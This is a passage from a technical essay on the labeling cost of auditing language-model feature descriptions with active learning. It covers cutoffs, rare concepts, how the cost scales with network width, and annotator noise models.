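| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 20 | 14 |

The general theorems guarantee much smaller savings than this. For a grid of 101 possible cutoffs, with ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz's theorem requires seven batches of 39 judgements, or 273 in total, which is hardly fewer than random judging needs. At ε = 0.0001 and a correspondingly finer grid, it requires 840, against about 30,000 random judgements. The formulas are a better guide to how the number of judgements grows than to how many any one feature needs.

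Each question depends on the previous answer, so annotators can't answer the seven questions for one feature at the same time. This hardly matters in a large audit, where they can answer the first question for thousands of features before moving on to the second.

The cutoff also gives the description's recall. If the cutoff lies 30% of the way up the line, recall is 70%, and seven judgements are enough to measure it to within one percentage point. Measuring recall that precisely from random texts would take about 18,400 judgements, by the formula in the first section. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that a sharp cutoff exists.

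That assumption may be false. A polysemantic feature could fire strongly on both sarcasm and legal disclaimers, so that fitting and non-fitting texts are mixed at every strength. Binary search would still produce a cutoff, and its seven answers might not reveal the problem. The auditor could test the rule on fresh random texts, but it would take 299 of them, all classified correctly, to show with 95% confidence that the rule is wrong on less than 1%. Passive learning needed the same number of judgements to find a rule. Active learning therefore greatly reduces the judgements needed to find a good rule, but not the number needed to check it without relying on its assumed form.

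Active learning has also had mixed results outside auditing. Hanneke notes that it has matched passive learning with fewer judgements in many applications, but that the same methods brought no benefit in an equally wide range of others, and some did worse than random choice.

### Rare concepts

A single cutoff suits a description that holds for all strong activations, but some descriptions hold only for a middle range of values. For example, if a direction in the network varies continuously from Tuesday to Wednesday, "late on Tuesday night" might fit only the texts in a narrow band of values. The natural rules are then intervals, "yes if the value lies between a and b", which have VC dimension 2.

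Let w be the frequency of the concept, meaning the share of texts inside the true interval. Hanneke shows that, for evenly spread texts, θ is the larger of 1/w and 4 when the definition allows r to be arbitrarily small. If r is smaller than w, any rule within r of the truth must have both its ends within r of the true ends, so these rules disagree on at most 4r of the texts. If r is slightly larger than w, a tiny interval anywhere on the line is within r of the truth, because it is wrong on at most slightly more than w of the texts. The region of disagreement is therefore the whole collection, and the ratio of its size to r is about 1/w.

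For a concept found in half of all texts, θ is 4. For one found in one text in 10,000, θ is 10,000, provided that ε is smaller than w. (If ε is larger than w, a rule that always answers "no" is already accurate enough, and useless.)

No algorithm can avoid needing this many judgements in the worst case. If we divide the line into 1/w equal stretches and the concept fills exactly one of them, each "no" rules out only one stretch, so the auditor may have to check nearly all of them. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* contains a proof of this for any active learner, using boxes, the equivalent of intervals when there are two or more measurements.

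If a concept appears in one text in 10,000 and the auditor will accept an error of a tenth of that (ε = 0.00001), random judging needs about 740,000 judgements for 95% confidence. The auditor can instead ask about texts spaced one ten-thousandth of the line apart. One of them is certain to fall inside the interval, so the first "yes" comes within about 10,000 judgements. Two binary searches, one for each end of the interval, then take 36 more. Choosing the texts this way cuts the number of judgements about seventyfold, but 10,000 is still a lot for one feature, and nearly all of them are needed to find the first example. Finding a single cutoff to the same accuracy takes only 17 judgements.

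*Activized Learning* reports that, for any set of rules with finite VC dimension and any fixed distribution of texts, some active learner needs fewer judgements than a given passive one for every non-trivial concept once ε is small enough. The 10,000 judgements spent on finding the first example do not grow as ε shrinks, so active learning eventually wins by a wide margin. The theorem covers only the judgements needed to find a good rule. For methods that must also determine when the rule is good enough, there are concepts on which no active learner can beat passive learning. This could happen with a concept that never occurs. Although the correct rule, "always no", is available from the start, the auditor has to check about 1/ε places to confirm that no interval of width ε has been missed.

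Starting with a known example of the concept removes most of the labeling effort. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) shows that θ is at most 4 for the intervals that contain a known example, however rare the concept is. The paper also points out that people who build classifiers often find such examples by searching. For instance, somebody building a hate-speech filter can find examples with a simple web search, whereas a random batch of text would probably contain none.

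Their algorithm alternates between searching and judging. It starts with one rule, "always no", and asks a person to search for a text that every surviving rule gets wrong. At this stage, that means any text containing the concept. The algorithm then allows intervals as rules and uses CAL to narrow them down. If another search finds a stretch that the rules have missed, the algorithm allows rules with two intervals, and so on. For a concept that fills k separate stretches, this takes at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, and the number of ordinary judgements grows only with k and powers of log(1/ε). With five stretches and ε at 0.00001, the limit is 21 searches.

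The guarantee assumes that a search finds nothing only when there is nothing left to find. But a person using a search engine may find nothing because they tried the wrong words.

### Texts on which the feature does not fire

For part of an audit, the auditor can use the network's activations to find examples. Even a concept that is rare in the collection is common among the texts on which the feature fires, so it takes only a few judgements to find a cutoff among those texts, and with it the recall.

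Precision also depends on the feature's misses, which are texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. Feature absorption is one cause. Activations don't help find misses, because an SAE feature is exactly zero on nearly all texts, so sorting by activation leaves those texts tied.

Reading random texts is a very weak test for such misses. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 10,000, always correctly, and an auditor gets judgements on 300 of the other texts, none of which contains the concept. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the concept appears in less than about 1% of those other texts. But 1% is a hundred times the rate at which the feature fires, so the feature could still be missing 99 out of every 100 occurrences. To show that it catches at least half of them, the auditor would need about 30,000 judgements without finding a miss. Showing that it catches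 90% would take about 270,000.

The auditor can do better by sorting the non-firing texts another way, such as by keywords or by similarity to texts on which the feature fires. The concept is less rare near the top of such a list, so active learning becomes useful again. But these methods tend to find texts like those the auditor already has. Suppose a feature described as "deception" fires on news reports of fraud but not on a negotiator's bluff. A search for texts similar to the fraud reports will mostly return more fraud reports.

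The auditor can also write a new passage that contains the concept and run the network to see whether the feature fires. Nobody has to judge the passage separately, because the auditor already knows what it contains. Learning theorists call a question about an invented example a membership query. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) compares learners that can ask about any example with learners that must choose from an existing pool, for rules that divide the examples along a flat boundary. If the pool covers every direction, and no flat slice through the centre holds a noticeable share of it, both kinds of learner need about the same number of judgements. Without these conditions, in some cases the pool learner needs about 1/ε judgements, even if the pool is unlimited, while the learner that can ask about any example needs only about log(1/ε).

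An auditor can write a single passage that proves a feature misses some instances of its concept. Finding such a miss by reading random text might take tens of thousands of judgements. The passage can't show how often the feature misses its concept in ordinary text, because passages an auditor invents are not a fair sample of how the concept naturally occurs.

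## How the judgements per feature grow with the network

A bigger network usually has more features to describe. Whether each feature also needs more judgements depends on the VC dimension and θ, which both depend on the set of rules the auditor has to search. If an SAE has already supplied a direction, the auditor only has to find the cutoff above which the description holds. The VC dimension is then 1 and θ is 2, so a binary search takes seven judgements to come within 1%, however large the network. Searching a richer set of rules takes more judgements.

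### Finding a direction

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents deception, but no SAE feature seems to fit. She can look for a direction herself, using the d activations at one layer. Each candidate rule takes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the input as deceptive if the sum is positive, so its boundary is flat and passes through the origin. The VC dimension of this set of rules is d, the width of the layer.

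Hanneke reports that θ lies between (π/4)√d and π√d if the activations are spread evenly over a sphere. Two rules whose directions differ by an angle φ disagree on a share φ/π of the sphere. The rules that disagree with the true one on at most a share r therefore point within an angle πr of it, and the points where at least one of them disagrees with it form a thin band around the true boundary. The √d arises because most of a sphere's surface in high dimensions lies close to any given equator, typically within about 1/√d of it, so even a thin band holds many points. For small r, the band's share of the sphere is about 2.5√d × r.

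With θ of order √d, the guarantee for CAL is roughly d^(3/2) log(1/ε) judgements, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. CAL collects judgements across the whole band, although any one rival rule gives different answers mostly on points much nearer the boundary. Margin-based methods, which Balcan, Broder and Zhang studied in 2007, keep a single best guess and collect judgements only on points very close to its boundary. They tolerate a few mistakes further out and, for evenly spread data, need only about d log(1/ε) judgements.

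No method can do much better than that. The auditor's direction is wrong on at most a share ε of texts only if it lies within an angle πε of the true one. The directions within that angle of any given direction make up less than sin(πε)^(d−1) of all possible directions, and n yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^n different conclusions. If the true direction could be anywhere, these conclusions must together cover every direction, so the auditor needs at least about (d − 1) log₂(1/(πε)) answers. At an error of 1%, that is about five answers per dimension.

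### How width grows with the number of weights

Each layer of a standard transformer has about 12d² weights: 4d² in the attention block, which moves information between words, and 8d² in the block of neurons. With L layers, the total is

W ≈ 12 L d²

without the tables that convert words into numbers. If the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, W grows as d³, and the width grows only as the cube root of W. A model with a thousand times as many weights is ten times as wide. It needs ten times as many judgements with a margin-based method, and the guarantee for CAL rises about 32-fold.

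This formula gives 85 million weights for the smallest GPT-2 and 174 billion for GPT-3, about 2,000 times as many. Including the word tables lowers the ratio to about 1,400. GPT-3 is 16 times as wide, slightly more than the cube-root rule predicts, because it has only eight times as many layers. The table gives the number of judgements for one direction, with logarithms to base 2 and unknown constants set to 1. The bottom row has no unknown constants.

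| Method | GPT-2 (d = 768), 1% error | GPT-3 (d = 12,288), 1% error | GPT-2, 0.01% error | GPT-3, 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random judging, d/ε | 77,000 | 1.2 million | 7.7 million | 123 million |
| CAL guarantee, d^(3/2) log(1/ε) | 141,000 | 9 million | 283,000 | 18 million |
| Margin-based, d log(1/ε) | 5,100 | 82,000 | 10,200 | 163,000 |
| Least possible | 3,800 | 61,000 | 8,900 | 143,000 |

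At 1% error, the guarantee for CAL is worse than the figure for random judging because the guarantee is loose. CAL itself can't require more judgements, since it only skips texts that a random judge would have read. The guarantee becomes useful at smaller errors, and the error must be smaller for wide networks than for narrow ones.

An SAE can replace most of this search if one of its features already matches the concept, because the auditor then only has to pick that feature from a list. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry enough information to pick one feature out of a million, whereas finding an unknown direction in GPT-3 takes 61,000. Even judging randomly chosen texts is fairly efficient here, because a computer can compare every feature with the same set of answers. Discarding every feature that is wrong on more than 1% of texts, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,700 judgements in total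 for a list of a million features and about 1,900 for 12 million.

These figures assume that a matching feature exists, which was the problem in the deception example. If none does, the auditor could try combining features, with rules such as "yes if feature A fires and feature B does not". Such rules are small decision trees. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the VC dimension of trees of height h as about 2^h (h + ln m), where m is the number of measurements a tree can use. For height two, that is about 63 with a million features and 73 with 12 million. A larger dictionary therefore makes the search only slightly longer, as long as the rule involves few features.

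### Why real activations are less convenient

The √d result assumes that activations are equally common in every direction. Under that assumption, any flat boundary through the origin has exactly half of all texts on its "yes" side, but concepts worth auditing are often rare. A rule for a rare concept needs a boundary away from the origin, which cuts off a small cap of the sphere. If the cap holds a share w of the texts, θ is at least about 1/w because, as with intervals, a tiny cap anywhere else is nearly as good a candidate. The auditor again has to find a first example before the geometry can reduce the number of labels needed.

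Language models' activations are also far from evenly spread. A few coordinates tend to be much larger than the rest, and texts on similar topics cluster together. Hanneke shows that if every region of the sphere contains between half and twice as many texts as it would under an even spread, θ can be at most four times as large. With a factor of ten instead of two, θ could be up to a hundred times as large. But if some regions contain no texts, which seems likely for real activations, the result gives no limit.

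Clusters alone need not make θ large. Hanneke also showed that if the texts are a mixture of two kinds, such as prose and computer code, θ for the mixture is at most the sum of the θ for each kind. Ten clusters with a small θ each would therefore have a combined θ no larger than the sum of those ten values.

Without any assumption about the data, active learning can lose most of its advantage. Suppose a network stores times of the week as points around a circle. A straight line can cut off any one point from all the others, so if the concept is a single moment, each "no" rules out only one moment. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures this problem with the star number, the largest number of texts on which rival rules can each differ from some base rule on just one text. The star number is 2 for cutoffs but infinite for flat boundaries in two or more dimensions,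 so even a narrow network can have this problem. When the star number is infinite, the worst-case number of judgements must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, as it does when the texts to judge are chosen at random.

Decision trees are just as sensitive to the arrangement of the data. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that, for n points on a regular grid and trees of height h, θ is at most of order (ln n)^h if no branch tests the same measurement twice. With a million points and trees of height two, (ln n)^h is about 190. If the points lie along a diagonal line instead, θ can be a million, and every point may need its own judgement. SAE activations are zero almost everywhere, so they don't look much like a regular grid.

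There may also be no direction that separates the concept perfectly. For this case, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues quote a general guarantee from Hanneke, in which the factor log(1/ε) becomes log(1/ε) + ν²/ε². Here ν is the error rate of the best available rule, and ε is how much higher the error rate of the auditor's rule may be. If the best direction is wrong on 5% of texts and the auditor wants to come within one percentage point of it, the guarantee gives a sufficient number of judgements about six times as large as for a perfect direction.

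### A rule as complex as the network

Some properties may not correspond to any direction or small combination of features. For example, whether a model will mislead its user in a given conversation could depend on the whole computation. An auditor who does not assume a simpler rule has to search all the rules that a network of the same size could compute.

*Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) cites a theorem that puts the VC dimension of the set of networks with W parameters and L layers between about WL log(W/L) and WL log W. The theorem covers plain feedforward networks, so it gives only a rough idea for transformers. WL alone is about a billion for the smallest GPT-2 and about 17 trillion for GPT-3. If the number of layers grows in proportion to their width, WL grows as W^(4/3), faster than the number of parameters.

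Choosing the examples well doesn't solve this, because Hanneke and Yang show that active learners also need a number of judgements at least proportional to the VC dimension in the worst case. At ten seconds each, 17 trillion judgements for a single property would take one person about 23 million years of full-time work. The bound is useless for planning an audit. It also describes practice poorly, since people routinely train large networks to classify text using far fewer labels than the network has weights.

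### Replacing network size with smoothness

Zhu and Nowak avoid relying on the size of the network by making an assumption about the concept. Let p(x) be the probability that a reader says "yes" to a text with activations x. They assume that p changes smoothly, so that texts with similar activations are about equally likely to get a "yes". The number of times p can be differentiated with bounded results is α, and a larger α means a smoother concept. A second number, β, measures how rare borderline texts are. The share of texts with p within t of one half is at most proportional to t^β.

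The learner then searches a set of networks that is just large enough to approximate any p this smooth. The size of that set depends on ε, α, β and the number of inputs d, but not on the size of the network under audit. Zhu and Nowak run a version of CAL on it that discards a rule only when its record is clearly worse than that of the best rule. It needs about

θ · ε^(−(d + 2α)/(α(1 + β)))

judgements, compared with ε^(−(d + 2α + αβ)/(α(1 + β))) for random judging. The value of θ here is the one for rules that differ on at least a share ε^(β/(1 + β)) of the texts. With two inputs, α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, active learning needs 1,000 × θ judgements and random judging needs 10,000. Since θ can't exceed 10 in this example, active learning is never worse, and it is ten times better if θ is close to 1.

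With 768 inputs instead of two, the same formula gives 10^386 × θ. The number of weights no longer appears in the formula, but the width now appears in the exponent. The exponent would stay small only if the concept's smoothness grew in proportion to the width, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

Zhu and Nowak's extension to a different family of concepts is more promising for wide networks. The family includes everything that a network with one hidden layer and limited total weight can compute. The exponent in their guarantee levels off as the width grows. For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee gives about 10,000 × θ judgements at both GPT-2's and GPT-3's widths. The theorem leaves out constants that may depend on the width, so the real figures could still differ a lot. But it shows that a simple concept need not be hard to learn just because the layer is wide.

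### Allowing "unclear" as an answer

Much of the effort in these bounds goes into borderline texts, where readers are almost evenly split and it takes many judgements to tell 51% from 49%. Zhu and Nowak also study a learner that may abstain on such texts. Each abstention counts as slightly less error than a random guess would produce on average, for example 0.49 of an error instead of 0.5.

Their algorithm keeps every candidate for p that fits the judgements so far and computes the highest and lowest values they give for each new text. If both values are close to one half, it abstains. It asks for a judgement only if the range includes one half but is too wide to justify abstaining. The number of judgements then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), whatever the share of borderline texts.

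This suits an audit well, because an auditor can describe a feature without deciding whether every mild exaggeration counts as sarcasm. The auditor can report some texts as unclear or pass them to an expert.

The saving depends on how much less an abstention is penalized than a guess. If an abstention counts as 1/2 − γ of an error, the number of judgements can grow as 1/γ raised to a power that increases with the width. Zhu and Nowak prove that no active learner can avoid this in general, even when a single artificial neuron computes the concept. For example, a neuron might exceed the "yes" threshold only in a small corner of the space. The corner's share of the space shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added, so the auditor must again search for a rare concept.

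Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Machine Learning*, which includes this work, leaves the size of θ for neural networks largely open. Zhu and Nowak prove that θ stays below a constant if the data fall into separate clusters, with few texts in very small clusters and no borderline texts. They also show that θ grows more slowly than 1/ε whenever the data can take only countably many values. A language model's inputs meet that condition, because there are only countably many finite texts, but the result guarantees a saving only once ε is small enough, which might be far below any error an auditor cares about. Zhu asks for more general conditions that keep θ small, and leaves open whether a network learner can adapt when nobody knows α and β in advance, as would be normal in an audit.

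### Testing a description already given

The number of judgements per feature grows with the network's width only because the auditor has to search for a rule. If somebody else has proposed the rule, the auditor only has to test it, and the number of judgements doesn't depend on the width.

To show with confidence 1 − δ that a description, together with a cutoff, is wrong on less than a share ε of texts, the auditor needs about

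n = ln(1/δ)/ε

judgements, all of which must agree with the description. The 299 judgements needed for 1% error and 95% confidence are therefore the same for GPT-2, GPT-3 or any other model. It makes no difference whether the description came from a linear probe, a language model or a lucky guess, provided that the test texts are fresh.

However, a test that allows no mistakes often rejects good descriptions. A description that is wrong on 0.5% of texts meets the 1% standard, but it would fail the 299-text test about 78% of the time. To accept that description and reject one that is wrong on 1% of texts, with 95% confidence in each case, an auditor needs roughly 3,100 judgements, regardless of the width.

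Model size can still matter indirectly, through the number of descriptions. If the auditor splits δ evenly across a million features, the zero-mistake test takes about 1,700 judgements per feature. With 12 million features, it takes about 1,900, only about 15% more.

For a targeted audit of ten concepts in a model as wide as GPT-3, learning all ten directions to 1% error with a margin-based method would take about 820,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, that is more than a year of full-time work. Testing ten directions that somebody else proposed would take 2,990 judgements, or about eight hours. An auditor therefore has good reason to leave finding directions to machines and use human judgements only for testing. In a full audit built on an SAE, the effort then grows mainly with the number of features, since the judgements needed per feature hardly increase.

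### What the bounds say about actual effort

An upper bound is a number of judgements that is enough, but an auditor may need far fewer. For a single cutoff, a general theorem gave a bound of 273 judgements, while CAL needed about 11 on average. The formulas for directions and networks also leave constants unspecified, and a constant of 10 instead of 1 would raise the margin-based figures almost as much as going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 does. So even if the bound for GPT-3 is 16 times the bound for GPT-2, a real audit of GPT-3 may not take 16 times as many judgements per concept.

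The lower bound for directions is firmer, but it assumes that the auditor starts with no idea where the direction lies. In practice she can start from the average difference between a few deceptive and a few honest texts, or search only directions along which the activations vary a lot. Both shortcuts use information that doesn't come from judging one text at a time, and they may explain why linear probes often work with a few hundred examples.

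Researchers could estimate θ for real activations without human judgements, because its definition involves only the candidate rules and the distribution of texts. They could take a known direction, generate many others that agree with it on 99% of texts, and count the texts on which at least one of them disagrees with it. The estimate would be too low, because a sample of directions would miss some disagreements, but even a rough figure would show whether √d is close to the true value. No published work appears to report such a measurement for a large language model.

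## What annotators' errors add

Binary search places a cutoff to within 1% with seven judgements, but only if all seven are right. A wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the line, and later answers can't correct it. If each answer has a 13% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 38% of the time. CAL has the same problem, because it permanently discards the perfect rule after one wrong answer. An auditor therefore has to collect extra answers, and how many depends on the kind of mistakes people make.

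### Models of error, from mild to severe

As before, p(x) is the probability that a reader says "yes" to a text x. An answer carries little information when p(x) is close to one half, so most models of error limit how often this happens.

In the mildest model of annotator error, every answer has the same probability η of being wrong. Under bounded error, also called Massart noise, that probability can vary between texts but never exceeds some η below one half. For example, annotators might misjudge a recipe 1% of the time and a dry joke 30% of the time.

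Tsybakov noise allows some texts on which readers split almost evenly, provided that such texts are rare. It is the condition that Zhu and Nowak used, in which a larger β means fewer borderline texts. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, proved that random judging then needs about

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε^((2 + β)/(1 + β))

judgements, which closed a gap between the upper and lower bounds that had stood for twenty years. Here ε is the excess error, meaning how much worse the auditor's rule may be than the best one. With ε at 1% and constants ignored, β = 1 gives 1,000 judgements per unit of d. Bounded error gives about 100, and β = 0, which puts no limit on borderline texts, gives 10,000. Active learners do better under Tsybakov noise. Hanneke and Yang proved that they eventually need fewer judgements than random judging for any set of rules with a finite VC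 dimension. Their method estimates how much readers disagree about each text, so that it doesn't spend too many questions on the most disputed ones.

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model in which each annotator has one probability of missing a concept that is present and another of reporting one that is absent. These rates are unknown at first, so a computer starts from the majority votes, estimates each annotator's rates against them, recalculates the likely answers with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats until the results settle. If errors are independent and each annotator's two error rates are equal, the right weight for an annotator with error rate η is ln((1 − η)/η). Someone who errs 5% of the time gets a weight of 2.9 and someone who errs 30% of the time gets 0.85, so one annotator with the lower error rate outvotes three with the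 higher rate.

The most severe model, called agnostic, makes no assumptions about the answers. Annotators may split evenly on a large share of the texts or all mislabel the same ones, and the auditor's set of candidate rules may not contain a correct one.

### How many answers a majority vote needs

With a fixed error rate, the auditor can ask m people the same question and take the majority answer. On average a share η of them are wrong, so the majority fails only if the share of wrong answers exceeds its average by at least 1/2 − η. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2m(1/2 − η)²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for m gives

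m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(1/2 − η)²)

For δ = 1%, the formula requires 17 answers per question if η is 13% and 32 if η is 23%. Exact binomial probabilities show that fewer are enough. At 13%, seven answers suffice, with the majority wrong 0.7% of the time. At 23%, 17 suffice, while 15 give an error of 1.04%, slightly above the limit. With three answers per question, a common choice, the majority would be wrong 4.6% of the time at the lower rate and 13.4% at the higher one.

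An auditor can save more labels by stopping as soon as one answer leads by k votes. If each annotator errs with probability η, the verdict is wrong with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − η)/η)^k). A lead of three votes keeps this below 1% when η = 13%, and a lead of four does when η = 23%.

| Error rate η | Formula | Exact majority vote | Stopping at a fixed lead, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17 | 7 | 4.0 |
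| 23% | 32 | 17 | 7.3 |
| 40% | 231 | about 130 | 59 |
| 49% | 23,026 | about 13,500 | about 5,600 |

Early stopping helps most on easy texts, where the first few people agree. If a third of readers get a text wrong, stopping at a lead of three takes seven answers on average, the same as the fixed vote. If readers split evenly, it takes nine on average, and the verdict is arbitrary. The auditor also needs a reasonable estimate of η to choose the lead.

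At an annotator error rate of η = 13%, binary search succeeds 95% of the time if each of its seven questions gets seven answers, for a total of 49. At η = 23%, it needs 119 answers for the same success rate. Errors add more work to the test that allows no mistakes in 299 texts, because a single wrong verdict fails a perfect description. For a perfect description to pass that test 95% of the time at η = 13%, 17 people must vote on each text, which takes 5,083 answers in all.

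An auditor who only wants to measure a description's accuracy needs fewer judgements if each text is labeled once. If the description is wrong on a share e of texts and annotators err at rate η, single answers agree with it at the rate 1 − η − e(1 − 2η), so an auditor who knows η can solve for e. This correction multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − 2η), so the same precision requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many texts. At η = 13%, the 738 judgements from the first section become about 1,350, compared with 5,166 for a seven-person vote on every text. But an error of one percentage point in η shifts the estimate of e for a good description by about 1.4 points, so the auditor needs some texts with known answers to measure η.

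### Why rare concepts suffer most

Suppose one text in 1,000 contains the concept, and one person judges each text with an error rate of 13%. About 130 of the 999 texts without the concept will get a mistaken "yes", and the one text with it has an 87% chance of getting a correct "yes". On average, only about one "yes" in 150 is correct.

These errors make measured precision far too low. Suppose the feature fires only on the true case, so its description is perfect. People wrongly say that 130 other texts contain the concept, and the feature doesn't fire on those, so measured precision is 0.7% instead of 100%. Measured recall is still 87%, because it depends only on texts where the feature fires. For a concept found in one text in 10,000, people would wrongly label about 1,300 texts for each true case.

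A seven-person vote on all 1,000 texts takes 7,000 answers and still leaves about seven false positives. Rechecking only the texts that got a "yes" takes about 1,150 answers over four rounds and leaves 0.3 false positives on average. But the true case has to get a "yes" in every round, which happens only 57% of the time. Rechecking some of the "no" answers would help recover it, but that means returning to a much larger group of texts.

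A rare concept requires more agreement among annotators. Each "yes" beyond the number of "no" votes multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. If the odds start at 1 to 999, a lead of three "yes" votes raises the probability to only 23%, and it takes a lead of six to reach 99%. Bayesian methods of pooling ratings do this calculation automatically.

The same problem affects the search for texts that contain a concept but don't activate the feature. At an error rate of 13%, reading the 30,000 texts in the earlier example would produce about 3,900 false alarms.

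Applying a single error rate to every text probably overstates the effect of annotators' errors. Annotators will hardly ever label a recipe sarcastic, so the false-positive rate on unrelated text should be well below 13%. But if only one text in 1,000 is a true case, even a 1% rate produces about ten false positives for each true case. For rare concepts, an auditor therefore needs to know the false-positive rate itself, which an average over all kinds of mistakes can hide.

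### How arbitrary error ends the exponential saving

In the agnostic setting, the auditor wants a rule with error at most ν + ε, where ν is the best available rule's error rate, measured against people's answers.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, illustrate the difficulty with a collection of one text. Readers say "yes" to it with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the auditor has to choose between a rule that labels it "yes" and one that labels it "no". The wrong choice has an error rate 2ε higher than the right one. Finding out which way readers lean takes on the order of 1/ε² answers, as it would for a slightly biased coin, and the auditor can't reduce that number by choosing examples cleverly because there is only one.

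Now suppose that readers split almost evenly on a share 2ν of the texts and agree on the rest. Every rule is wrong about half the time on the disputed texts, so the best error rate is about ν. For the better answer to matter by ε overall, readers must lean towards it by about ε/(4ν). Detecting so small a lean takes on the order of (ν/ε)² answers. With a VC dimension of d, there can be d disputed texts, each with its own lean to discover. The total is then of order

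d ν² / ε²

*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) traces this lower bound to Kääriäinen (2006) and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009). The table compares the bound with error-free binary search for ν = 5% and d = 1. It sets unknown constants to 1, and its last column omits a smaller term of order d/ε.

| Excess error ε | Binary search, no errors | Active learning, ν²/ε² | Random judging, ν/ε² |
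|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 25 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| 0.01% | 14 | 250,000 | 5 million |

Reducing ε tenfold takes three or four more answers if annotators make no errors, but a hundred times as many if their errors can be arbitrary. This hundredfold increase occurs only when the auditor wants ε to be smaller than ν. Price and Zhou report that for A², the first algorithm for this setting, the number of answers needed to find a cutoff grows only as log(1/ε), as long as ε is more than 16 times ν. An auditor who accepts an error somewhat above the lowest her annotators allow can therefore avoid most of the extra labeling.

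The effort depends on more than the value of ν. Suppose a perfect cutoff exists and ν is 13% because people make random slips on every text. Binary search with nine answers per question then finds the cutoff to within 0.1%, with 95% confidence, using 90 answers. If ν is instead 13% because readers split almost evenly on 26% of the texts, the lower bound is on the order of 17,000 answers. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy report a general result, also from Kääriäinen, that the exponential reduction in answers remains if the chance of error on every text stays a fixed margin below one half and the auditor's set of rules includes the one that gives the likelier answer. Before choosing a method, an auditor should therefore have several people judge a sample of texts to see whether disagreement is spread across all of them or concentrated in some.

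Methods for the agnostic setting have to avoid discarding a good rule after one bad answer. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, adapted CAL to do this. For each new text, the algorithm finds the best rule that labels it "yes" and the best that labels it "no", and compares their errors on the texts so far. If one rule is clearly worse, the algorithm infers the other rule's answer. Otherwise it asks a person. Early on it asks about almost everything, because a few answers aren't enough to tell whether a rule is bad or did badly by chance.

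Price and Zhou give every rule a weight and multiply it by about 0.82 whenever the rule disagrees with an answer, so a good rule can recover from several mistakes. Their algorithm also picks at random among many informative texts, because always asking about the most informative one would let a few badly placed errors mislead it. When ε is at least a constant multiple of ν, the algorithm needs at most about log N times as many answers as the best possible method (for slightly different error targets), where N is the number of meaningfully different rules. They prove that finding a strategy that always does substantially better is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it.

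As in Zhu and Nowak's work, letting the learner answer "unclear" can restore the exponential saving, even if no rule in the set is correct. In the one-text example, the learner can abstain without asking anybody. If an abstention counts as 1/2 − γ of an error, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's bound is about dθ/γ² judgements times the square of a logarithm. If an auditor counts an abstention as 0.49 of an error, γ is 0.01 and 1/γ² is 10,000. Counting it as 0.4 reduces 1/γ² to 100.

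### Why active learning still beats random judging

For about twenty years, it was unclear whether choosing examples always helps in the agnostic setting. The general guarantees multiplied ν²/ε² by θ or something similar, so they showed a saving only when θ was small. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proved that, for every set of rules, the best active method has a leading term smaller than that of passive learning by a factor proportional to ν. The disagreement coefficient doesn't appear in that term.

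*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) establishes, up to constant factors, how many judgments random judging requires. Ignoring δ, the number is about dν/ε² + d/ε. Multiplying the first term by ν gives dν²/ε², the same order as the lower bound, so no active method can improve on Hanneke's leading term by more than a constant factor.

The lower-bound example shows where the factor ν comes from. The disputed texts make up only 2ν of the collection, so with ν at 5%, nine out of ten random judgements fall on undisputed texts. An active learner can request judgements on the disputed texts instead.

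To do so, the learner first has to find the disputed texts. Hanneke and colleagues, whose own algorithm takes the same approach, describe it as isolating regions with different levels of noise. The learner looks for two rules that have almost equally good records but disagree on many texts. Exactly one of the two rules matches the answer on each of those texts, so if their records are equal, each rule is wrong on half of them. The learner sets these disputed texts aside for heavier questioning. If each rule errs on a share ν of all the texts, the two can disagree on at most 2ν of them, so the disputed region can't be large.

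The improvement could be substantial for an auditor looking for a direction in a layer as wide as GPT-3's. Dasgupta and colleagues define θ here using only distances of at least ν + ε, so θ can't exceed 1/(ν + ε). That limit is about 17 when ν is 5% and ε is 1%, and evenly spread activations in 12,288 dimensions reach it. If we ignore constants and smaller terms, the old guarantee is about 5.1 million judgements, not far below the 6.1 million for random judging, while Hanneke's leading term is about 307,000.

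"Always better" refers to the leading term, which dominates once ε is small enough compared with ν. The other terms still depend on the shape of the problem. If ν is zero, the leading term vanishes and the other terms must cover all the judgements that error-free learning requires. For a concept found in one text in 10,000, that includes roughly 10,000 judgements to find the first example. If ν and ε are both 0.00001, the leading term for an interval is about two judgements, so finding that example would still take nearly all the judgements.

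### Errors that more answers cannot remove

Calculations of a majority vote's accuracy assume that annotators make mistakes independently, but annotators who share a misunderstanding tend to make the same mistakes. If the instructions don't specify whether a bluff at poker counts as deception, most annotators may settle on the same wrong interpretation, and adding more annotators won't correct it.

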